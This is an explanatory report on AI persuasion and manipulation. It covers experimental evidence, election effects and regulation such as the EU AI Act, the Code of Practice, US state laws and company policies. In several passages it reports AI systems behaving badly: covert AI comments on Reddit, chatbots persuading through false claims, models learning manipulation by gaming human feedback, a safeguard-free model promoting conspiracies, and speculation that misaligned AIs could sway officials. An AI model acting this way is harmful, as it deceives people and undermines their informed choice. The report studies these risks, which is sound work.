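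Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the election shows the laboratory results do not carry over. He reasons that if AI adverts had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is decent evidence against an enormous effect but doesn't rule out an ordinary one. At the $200 per vote that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for untested advertising, $187 million would win 935,000 votes. That is less than 1% of the more than 100 million people who have voted in recent midterms, which is too small to detect given a four-point polling error. Also, using AI to make the pictures does not mean that anyone tuned the advert to people's responses.

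Tadepalli finds no sign of success in foreign influence operations either. OpenAI's first report on them, from 2024, described five that used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far an operation spreads among real audiences, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts. But those operations used older models, and OpenAI could report only the ones it had caught.

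A better documented case comes from Reddit. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly been posting AI-written comments there for months. In an unpublished draft that never went through peer review, the researchers claimed that the comments changed people's minds at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing them. Because this happened on a real forum, it weakens the claim that AI persuasion happens only in paid studies. It was still an easy setting, because everyone who posted there had asked for counterarguments.

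### Why people may be hard to fool

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than most accounts of propaganda suppose. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed the listener, people would have evolved to stop listening, so communication could survive only if listeners could filter what they heard. In his account, people compare a claim with what they already believe, look for good reasons to accept it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has an interest in misleading them. When in doubt, they usually keep the belief they have.

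Mercier accepts that false rumours spread, but thinks many have little effect on behaviour. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding abused children. One man went there with a rifle to free them. Nearly all the others made no such attempt, which is hard to understand if they believed the rumour in the way they would believe that their own street was on fire.

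This fits the weak effects of campaign contact and the small shifts among Americans in the chatbot study by Hause Lin and colleagues. It is less reassuring where people know little. A voter can reject a false claim about a famous candidate by comparing it with what she has already heard, but she has nothing to check an invented council tax figure against. People in the debating study could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

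Vigilance also depends on arguing back, which people may do less with software. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which a language model disagreed with participants on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded than those who believed they were talking to another person. Many saw an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

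### Where the average misleads

The 1% in the example is the response to strangers who text or advertise. Assistants don't have the problem of low response, because people come to them with questions. About 60% of Americans use AI to search for information at least some of the time, according to an AP-NORC poll cited in Campaigns & Elections' *Democrats Won in 2025. They're Still Not Ready for 2026* (2026). *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, describes a survey for a foundation of political consultants. It found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary, though only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

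If an assistant reaches 60% of people and its slant moves them by only 1 point, 40% of which lasts, the average lasting shift is 0.24 points. That is six times the campaign's, and each new question to the assistant renews it. The 1 point is a guess, and a slant large enough to matter might lead users to switch assistants. But whoever controls the answers would have the most power over these people's opinions. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises the possibility that companies funded by advertising will sell that control to the highest bidder. The review also allows that language models may add little to what existing persuasion industries can do.

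Outsiders already try to influence the answers. Political campaigns now hire people to make their websites easier for AI systems to read. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* describes asking Google's AI what Jack Ciattarelli, the Republican candidate for governor of New Jersey in 2025, would do on healthcare. The answer cited none of his pages and drew on older sources, including two organisations that had endorsed his opponent. An answer like this could affect a voter even if nobody had planned it.

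Private conversations are also hard to inspect. Journalists can find a misleading television advert and criticise it, but as Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out, only the user sees what a chatbot tells them. This limits Tadepalli's argument, which relies on the obvious and unpersuasive bots he has seen on Twitter, because a persuasive bot might look like a person, as the Zurich comments apparently did. But covert persuasion on a scale large enough to swing a country should still leave some trace in surveys, even if nobody can identify its source.

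A persuader may not care about the average effect. Convincing one official who approves a contract can be worth more than moving a million voters by 0.04 points, even though it leaves national opinion unchanged. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that AI systems could influence such a person through their allies, constituents and social media feed as well as directly. That would avoid the attention bottleneck, since the target would keep encountering the message. But it would require controlling many sources at once, and the post argues that this is a danger without giving evidence that anyone has done it.

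Small shifts can also decide close contests. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about 6 million. A campaign that changed 0.04% of those votes would have changed about 2,400. But a shift of 0.04 points on an attitude scale does not translate directly into votes. Few campaigns know in advance which contest will be that close, and the opponent will be spending money there too.

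### Warnings, training and labels

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in the 1960s that people could be inoculated against persuasion much as they are against disease. They are warned that someone will try to persuade them, then shown a weak version of the argument along with its refutation. Newer versions teach people to recognise general persuasion techniques, such as scare stories or false choices between two extremes.

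In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos of this kind as adverts on YouTube. Within a day of watching, viewers were about 5% better than a control group at recognising the technique. The effect is small, but a video under two minutes long can reach millions of people cheaply. In 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed people who had played an online game in which they spread fake news. The benefit lasted at least three months among players who took regular tests, which probably acted as reminders. Without the tests, it had largely faded after two months.

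People can learn to recognise a technique without making better judgements. When Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with such games in 2023, they found that players had become more suspicious of news in general without getting better at telling true from false. This would protect someone from a chatbot's lies but also make them doubt accurate information. The training also targets tricks such as fear and false choices, while the most persuasive chatbots mainly made factual claims, some of them false. Learning to check a claim against another source would be more useful, but few people will check 37 claims after a nine-minute conversation.

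Software might give the warnings instead. *Proactive Defense* (Volkova, Dupree and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find 23 persuasion techniques in synthetic texts. The models were good at spotting appeals to authority and fear. For red herrings, which distract from the issue, several models scored below 0.20 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The system also rewrote texts to remove the manipulation, but software judged the results by measures such as sentiment, which can't show whether a reader would be harder to persuade.

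Labels telling people that they are talking to an AI seem to do little once the conversation has started. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, some participants talked to a chatbot that said it was an AI and others to one that claimed to be human. The difference in persuasive effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. The chatbots moved opinion by 0.363 points, so the label probably removed no more than about a fifth of the effect. The difference was still undetectable after five weeks. Tomaino's studies suggest that a label could even increase persuasion by discouraging people from arguing.

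An AI label can still affect whether the conversation happens. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes an Ohio candidate whose AI system called almost 1,000 voters in 2024. Nearly all hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI. A label may therefore protect people more from unwanted callers than from an assistant they have chosen to ask for advice. Campaigns also often leave labels out. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that only 27% of 220 AI-made adverts identified before the midterms carried one.

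### An AI on the other side

An opposing AI could supply the facts that a persuasive chatbot leaves out, and there is some evidence that such a system can correct beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and argue against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later, a more lasting effect than most political conversations have had.

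However, those participants had agreed to the conversation. Someone who enjoys a chatbot that confirms their suspicions has little reason to open one that disputes them, so the defender faces the same attention bottleneck as the persuader. An opponent also can't answer claims made in a private conversation unless the user shares them. The forum post adds that even when two AI systems debate in front of a person, they may not be able to catch each other's lies, and it's unclear how reliably the person would reach the truth.

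An assistant the person already uses could overcome some of these difficulties by checking messages as they arrive, much as a spam filter does. It would need access to those messages, and the person would have to trust whoever runs it.

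## What existing law and company rules forbid

Most legal limits on persuasion, such as bans on hidden images in television adverts, cover only one technique, medium or audience. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is broader. Since 2 February 2025, its Article 5 has banned some kinds of manipulation by AI systems in any medium, whether the aim is to sell, recruit or win votes. But the ban applies only when several conditions are all met, and most of the tuning for persuasion that researchers have tested would fail to meet at least one.

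### The European ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) has four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. That means they appreciably impair people's ability to decide in an informed way, and so lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made.
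4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) set out how the Commission interprets each condition. According to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

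The Commission's first draft of the Act covered only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament had the other two added, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A subliminal technique influences people who are unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. The guidelines' examples include words flashed too briefly to notice, sounds masked by other sounds, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. The altered photographs that Veerabadran and colleagues tested would probably qualify, since they biased the choices of people who felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but the bias was small and nobody was harmed.

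Manipulative techniques are those that undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission says it can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system can learn to manipulate from its training data or by gaming the human feedback it receives. For example, software that learned to frighten patients into signing consent forms could break the law. The Act is therefore closer to the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, which depends on the likely effect, than to the one by Susser and colleagues, which requires intention. It also protects people who know that someone is trying to influence them but can't resist. The guidelines exempt incidental manipulation, provided the company took suitable precautions.

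Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that simply gets facts wrong may be exempt if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards. The exemption does not cover systems meant for or used in sensitive settings such as health or elections.

The third condition requires a substantial effect. Regulators must assess how the technique would probably affect an average member of the group it targets, though they may consider a particular person if the manipulation was personalised. They need not prove that anyone decided differently. The Commission borrows much of this from EU consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, as the surgeon's survival rate might. The consumer-law test is not statistical either, so it doesn't require a fixed share of people to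 fall for the technique.

This makes it hard to say what the experiments would prove in court. Meta's trained advert-writing model got about two more people in a thousand to click. That is a real effect on a population, but it hardly shows that the adverts substantially impaired the average viewer's judgement, and nobody can tell which two people clicked because of the wording.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission lists factors to consider, including how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the harm to each individual must itself be significant. If a slanted assistant cost ten million people €5 each, the ban would probably not apply, even though they would lose €50 million in total.

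Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems from exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Here regulators don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people may already be less able to make one. The guidelines give as examples a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and software that targets poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this provision because anyone can be lonely, although exploiting it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

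Anyone who breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly.

### A jingle, a campaign chatbot and a sponsored assistant

Suppose a detergent company uses a music generator like MusicRL to tune a jingle until people can't get it out of their heads. Listeners hear every note, so the jingle isn't subliminal in the everyday sense. But the Commission's definition includes influence whose effects people don't notice, and listeners may not realise that the jingle made them pick up the detergent. Taken literally, the definition would cover much advertising, even though the guidelines elsewhere describe advertising as legitimate in itself.

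The jingle more clearly fails the other conditions. A tune in the head doesn't stop anyone from comparing prices, and buying the wrong detergent is not a significant harm. In a similar case from the guidelines, a music platform infers listeners' emotions and recommends songs to suit them. The European Commission considers this outside the ban as long as it does not leave people anxious or depressed. A jingle for high-interest loans, played to people already in debt, would be less clearly outside the ban, though much more because of the loan and the choice of audience than because of the melody.

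A chatbot trained to shift votes comes closer to breaking the ban. If it works like the most persuasive chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, which hid their aim and made many false claims, a regulator could call it deceptive. The company could not easily plead honest error, since elections are one of the sensitive settings. Distorting how people form opinions also counts under the guidelines.

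Harm is difficult to establish, because a voter who switches candidates after a misleading conversation has lost neither money nor health. The guidelines allow for broader harm to society as well as harm to individuals, and protecting democracy is among the Act's aims, so a court might take a wider view. Until one does, a campaign's lawyers would have a good defence. A chatbot that disclosed whom it worked for and gave accurate facts would be persuading lawfully, however many votes it changed.

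Other parts of the Act apply to this chatbot. Under transparency rules in force since 2 August 2026, it has to tell people that it is an AI. Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasion when a chatbot did so. The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. But amendments have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

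The assistant that secretly steers users to a sponsor's worse product uses the most obviously manipulative technique of the three. The Hong Kong experiment is also good evidence that it would work, because participants with biased assistants made bad choices far more often. Whether Article 5 applies depends mainly on what the sponsor sells, because steering someone to put their savings into a ruinous investment would cause significant harm, while steering them to mediocre headphones would not.

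Older consumer law would cover the headphones case. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, from 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices that could change what an average consumer buys, whether or not they cause significant harm. It also bans search results that hide paid rankings. Its general ban on misleading omissions would cover hidden payment in an assistant's answer, which is not exactly a search result. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that OpenAI already shows adverts to some ChatGPT users. Adverts are lawful in principle if users can recognise them as adverts, but recommendations that a sponsor has secretly bought are unlawful.

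The European Commission wants to update consumer law with a Digital Fairness Act. In 2025 it held a public consultation on manipulative interface design, addictive features and personalised adverts that exploit vulnerabilities, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The Act forbids nothing yet, because Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on a text. Consumer law also governs only purchases and similar transactions, so attempts to influence votes fall under other rules.

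### Manipulation as a systemic risk

The AI Act places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can spread across the EU market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can show that it is doing so. Its safety chapter requires every signatory to address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation".

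The Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, whether through deception, personalised targeting or simply persuasion. This is wider than Article 5 because nobody has to show that any one voter suffered significant harm, which matters for the campaign chatbot. It also covers attempts to win over a single powerful official.

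A company that signs commits itself to a series of steps before it releases a model:

1. It writes scenarios of how someone could use the model to manipulate people.
2. It tests the model with state-of-the-art methods, which can include experiments on people.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.
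5. It decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it has to reduce the risk before going ahead, for instance by restricting or withholding the model.
6. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report with its test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test.

The Code also requires the testers to get as much out of the model as a realistic abuser could. This matters for persuasion because a company that tested an open model without a reward model to pick its replies would underestimate what a campaign could do with it.

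But the company decides where one level ends and the next begins. The Code does not specify whether a shift of 10 or 20 points in a nine-minute conversation is acceptable, or whether the effect has to last a month. Belli, who worked on machine-learning ethics at Twitter, objects that the AI Act and SB 53, a Californian safety law, let companies choose their own methods and define the harmful behaviour themselves, and that neither law requires a third party to confirm the results. The Code is stricter than he suggests on that last point, because signatories must normally let qualified outsiders test the model as well, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already judged safe.

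A bigger gap is that these duties follow the size of the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of the training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

Meta trained the smallest version of its open model Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments). That took roughly 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet with a reward model, a model of that size was about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, but anyone can download an open model and tune it without telling the Commission.

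Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta didn't sign, but it is still bound by the Act and has to show that it complies in some other way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

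The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

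According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the AI Office enforces the Article 5 bans for systems that come from the same company as the underlying model and for those built into very large platforms or search engines, while national authorities handle the rest. The AI Office would therefore take the case if OpenAI secretly sold recommendations in ChatGPT, but a national authority would take it if a small political consultancy ran a deceptive chatbot on somebody else's model.

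The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) or 29 August (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Some concerned safety and security, including outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

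These reports mention no case specifically about manipulation. Such a case would be hard to build from outside the company because the conversations are private. Whistleblowers may be the best source of evidence, and the AI Office has opened a channel for them. An employee can know that the company trained its assistant to raise a sponsor's sales, which a user can't tell from a plausible recommendation.

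### Hidden messages and flashing images

Bans on subliminal advertising are much older than AI. In 1957 the American market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages during a film. He later admitted that he had too little data for the claim to mean anything, but by then it had caused alarm in several countries. Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive now prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications on television and on-demand video, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. In Britain, Ofcom's broadcasting code goes beyond advertising and forbids any technique that influences viewers' minds without their being fully aware of it.

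These rules require no proof that the technique causes harm, or even that it works. Lawmakers could be this strict because a broadcaster loses nothing of value when it is barred from hiding messages from its audience. Far more would be lost if equally strict rules applied to facts and arguments, which seem to account for most of the persuasion in the chatbot experiments.

Section 183 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes it a crime to electronically send images that can trigger seizures with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. The sender must know or suspect that the recipient has epilepsy, or be able to foresee that someone with the condition will see the images. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as a seizure, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Campaigners called it "Zach's law" after Zach Eagling, a boy with epilepsy whose charity walk in 2020 prompted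 strangers to post flashing images online.

This law comes closest to treating content as a weapon. The offence depends on what the sender intended, so someone whose video generator produced a dangerous flicker by accident would not be guilty under this section.

### Political adverts

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label showing who paid for them and which election they concern. Online, a campaign may target people only with data those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for this purpose. It may not profile them by sensitive characteristics such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions, and may not target anyone more than a year below voting age. It must also disclose whether it used AI to target the advert. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising on their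 services in the EU.

The regulation covers messages that political actors spread "by any means", so it probably applies to a campaign's chatbot. Regulators have not yet settled how to label a conversation that differs for every voter. The regulation mainly restricts the use of personal data, which made little difference to how persuasive chatbots were in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The label may be more useful, because people judge an argument partly by who is making it.

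### Companion chatbots in China and the United States

China's rules on human-like AI services, which came into force in July 2026, cover chatbots that imitate a personality and form an emotional connection with the user. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing these services with the goal of replacing users' social contacts, controlling their psychology or getting them addicted. It also prohibited emotional manipulation that leads people into unreasonable decisions, and required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

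The draft's rule on design goals restricts J, the objective in the tuning formula. The European ban depends on the technique and the damage, which usually become visible only after the system is in use. A regulator could check an objective earlier, by reading the company's training plans. But companies usually write goals such as "time spent" or "users who return the next day" in these plans rather than "addiction", so the regulator has to decide when an ordinary business measure amounts to a forbidden goal.

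American rules come mostly from the states. Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, a companion chatbot must disclose that it is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human, and its operator must have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. The operator must also remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has a similar law that also requires reminders for adults. Neither law limits how persuasive a companion may be, so a chatbot that complies could still praise a political candidate at length.

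Some states restrict particular kinds of influence:

- California has since 2019 banned bots that hide their artificial identity in order to deceive people into a purchase or a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply.
- Texas forbids AI systems that someone develops or deploys with the intention of encouraging suicide, self-harm, violence or crime. An earlier bill contained a broader ban on manipulation that resembled the European one, but legislators dropped it.
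- Utah requires mental-health chatbots to identify adverts and disclose sponsors, and forbids them to use what a person has told them to choose which adverts to show.

Utah's rule deals most directly with the sponsored assistant. Failing to disclose a sponsor breaks it, even without proof of harm, a distorted decision or intent. It applies only to mental-health chatbots, although people also confide in general assistants.

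### What developers forbid themselves

Companies also set rules for their own models, and the large developers disagree about how serious a risk persuasion is. In 2024, when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still covered persuasion, the company tested GPT-4o and rated the risk from its text as barely "Medium". The model's articles were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they were more persuasive on 3 of the 12 topics. OpenAI rated the risk from GPT-4o's voice as "Low", and the voice's effect on opinions had almost disappeared a week later.

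In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework. Those categories are now reserved for severe risks that meet several tests, including that the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

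The behaviour rules OpenAI published in 2025 let a model write persuasive political text for a general audience, but not text that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group for political ends. Like the European rules on political adverts, they mostly restrict personalisation. OpenAI's ban on campaigning covers much more, but the company can enforce it only against users it detects, and cannot enforce it against people who run an open model on their own computers.

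In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds at which a model needs extra protection. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm on a large scale. Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this threshold.

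In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. An AI model could change what participants believed and did about public policy, money and health when the researchers told it to manipulate them, though the results varied by topic and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not reliably predict how well it succeeded, so a company that counted such tactics in its transcripts could miss effective manipulation and block ineffective attempts.

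Anthropic's published January 2026 principles for its Claude models include a test that a model can apply to itself. If it is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable telling them about, it has probably gone wrong. The test resembles Susser and colleagues' observation that people feel played when they discover manipulation. It would rule out the secretly sponsored assistant. It would help less with a chatbot that lists 37 claims, a third of them false, if the false ones were honest mistakes.

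Companies can change any of these rules when they like, as OpenAI did. But OpenAI has signed the European Code, which requires signatories to cover all four risks it names, including manipulation. The company therefore has to define levels of manipulative ability and test for them before releasing its most capable models in the EU, even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. The results go to the AI Office, and the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

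## Whether persuasion by automated systems should be regulated further

A political consultancy can download an open model, fine-tune it on data showing how people's opinions changed, and use it to argue with voters. If the consultancy discloses who is paying and states its facts accurately, the European ban on manipulation will probably not apply, and American law restricts it even less. Some lawyers and engineers want rules that would cover this case. Their opponents think any rule broad enough to do so would also forbid valuable speech.

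### The case for new rules

In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated. He treats manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and he objects to it partly because it insults their dignity. He also argues that manipulated choices are likely to serve people worse, because people usually know more about their own needs than an outsider does. This welfare argument holds even if manipulation leaves autonomy intact, as some philosophers think it can.

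Sunstein opposes turning the whole moral right into law because a general ban would be vague and too broad. He would start with practices that take people's money or time without their clear agreement, such as a subscription that is easy to start and very hard to cancel. He compares the worst of these to theft. An assistant that secretly recommends a sponsor's products closely resembles the subscription trap, but a campaign chatbot does not, since the voter loses no money.

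Consent is a problem in both cases, because people cannot agree to influence they can't see. Someone asking an assistant about pensions, for example, doesn't know that training has biased the answer. Sceptics reply that nobody consents to shop lighting or a friend's enthusiasm either. People can also consent to an aim without seeing every step towards it. A smoker who installs a chatbot to help her quit may be glad if it influences her in ways she doesn't notice. The argument therefore supports telling people what a system is designed to get them to do more than it supports banning the influence.

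Scale is another worry. A campaign that wants to spread a dishonest argument door to door has to find thousands of people willing to repeat it, and some of them will refuse or call a journalist. Software removes that check and can hold all the conversations at once. The usual reply is that printing and broadcasting also multiplied speech, that the other side can buy the same software, and that hardly any strangers respond to its messages. This reply is more convincing for campaign texts than for assistants, because a few companies run the assistants that most users rely on, and someone who gets a slanted answer has no opposing assistant in the same conversation.

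Finally, optimisation favours whatever persuades, true or false, and the most persuasive chatbots were usually less accurate. Elections and sales commissions also reward people for persuading, whether or not what they say is true. But a salesman who lies knows that he is lying, and a court can question him about it. When a reward model picks a false reply out of twelve, perhaps nobody has lied, in which case a law that requires intent would not apply to anyone. This is a strong reason to regulate the objectives that systems are optimised for and their foreseeable results, but a weaker reason to restrict persuasion itself, because developers can penalise fabrication without penalising other kinds of persuasion.

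### The case against

One objection to further regulation is that protecting persuasion is much of the purpose of free speech. Campaigns tested slogans on focus groups long before language models existed, and a law against optimised persuasion, read literally, would cover a charity that tests ten versions of its donation page. The best reply is that the law already treats speech differently when one person relies on another. For example, a lawyer may not secretly advise a client in somebody else's interest, though a pamphleteer may be as one-sided as he likes. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding sensitive data about their users should owe them similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". An assistant that people consult about their health and savings fits this description much better than a campaign chatbot, which nobody expects to be impartial.

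Listeners have rights as well. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressees' constitutional rights, even though the senders may have had none. In 2023, Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued similarly that restricting AI output restricts the people who use it to learn and form opinions, whether or not software has rights of its own. Peter Salib argues that the constitution does not protect such output as speech, because neither the developer nor the user decides what the model will produce. Even if listeners have a right to AI output, it gives a hidden sponsor little protection, because most people who want to hear an argument would also like to know who paid for it.

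Critics of regulation also say that nobody can enforce a ban on something as vague as manipulation. The surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate shows how hard it is to decide what counts. Defenders answer that courts have given workable meanings to "negligence" and "undue influence", case by case, over a long time. However, companies facing large fines don't wait for courts to settle what a law means. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU when they faced new duties on labelling and targeting, which are much clearer concepts than manipulation. Sunstein's approach of banning listed practices avoids most of this problem, but the list will always lag slightly behind new practices.

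A more serious danger is that officials would end up judging opinions. A government that can punish manipulative persuasion will be more likely to see it in its opponents than in its supporters. In July 2025, President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only what the government buys, but it shows how easily officials of any party could decide which slant counts as neutral. Rules that don't depend on the message, such as a duty to name the sponsor, would reduce the danger, but officials could still enforce them mainly against people they dislike.

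### Persuasion that corrects false beliefs

Some AI persuasion does good, and the main example is a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, with lasting effect. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked. Each participant gave reasons for the belief and rated its strength from 0 to 100. The model then argued against those reasons over three exchanges, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic.

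The average fall of about a fifth would take a belief from 80 to 64, and about a quarter of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale. The model did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

Later experiments have mostly supported the result. In 2025, Costello and colleagues varied the model's instructions to find out what caused the change, and the effect disappeared when the model could not use facts and evidence. In the same year, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well in both groups. These follow-ups share researchers with the original study, so replications by unconnected groups would be stronger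 evidence.

The same method can spread conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about them, and told it to argue either for or against. A version with its safeguards removed was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. The standard version did nearly as well, so OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory. But a corrective conversation afterwards reversed the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

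Banning persuasive chatbots would therefore remove a proven benefit, most of which might survive a narrower ban on persuasion through false claims. This makes the 2026 experiment the best evidence so far for regulating accuracy.

### What American courts have decided

Under the First Amendment, American courts normally uphold a law that restricts speech because of its content only if the government shows that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Persuasive power is not a good enough reason to restrict speech. Vermont once barred drug companies from using records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three, and wrote that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it".

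False speech has some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the court overturned the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Misleading commercial advertising has no protection, so a state can punish false claims made by a chatbot to sell a product much more easily than false claims it makes about a senator.

Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all is less settled. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, writing that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so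 the court never made a final decision on the question.

In another ruling that May, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken this as fact, partly because OpenAI warns users about errors and the journalist had not believed the statement. If other courts follow this reasoning, a general warning could protect a developer from much of the liability for false claims, though it would be odd to apply the same reasoning to a chatbot built to be believed.

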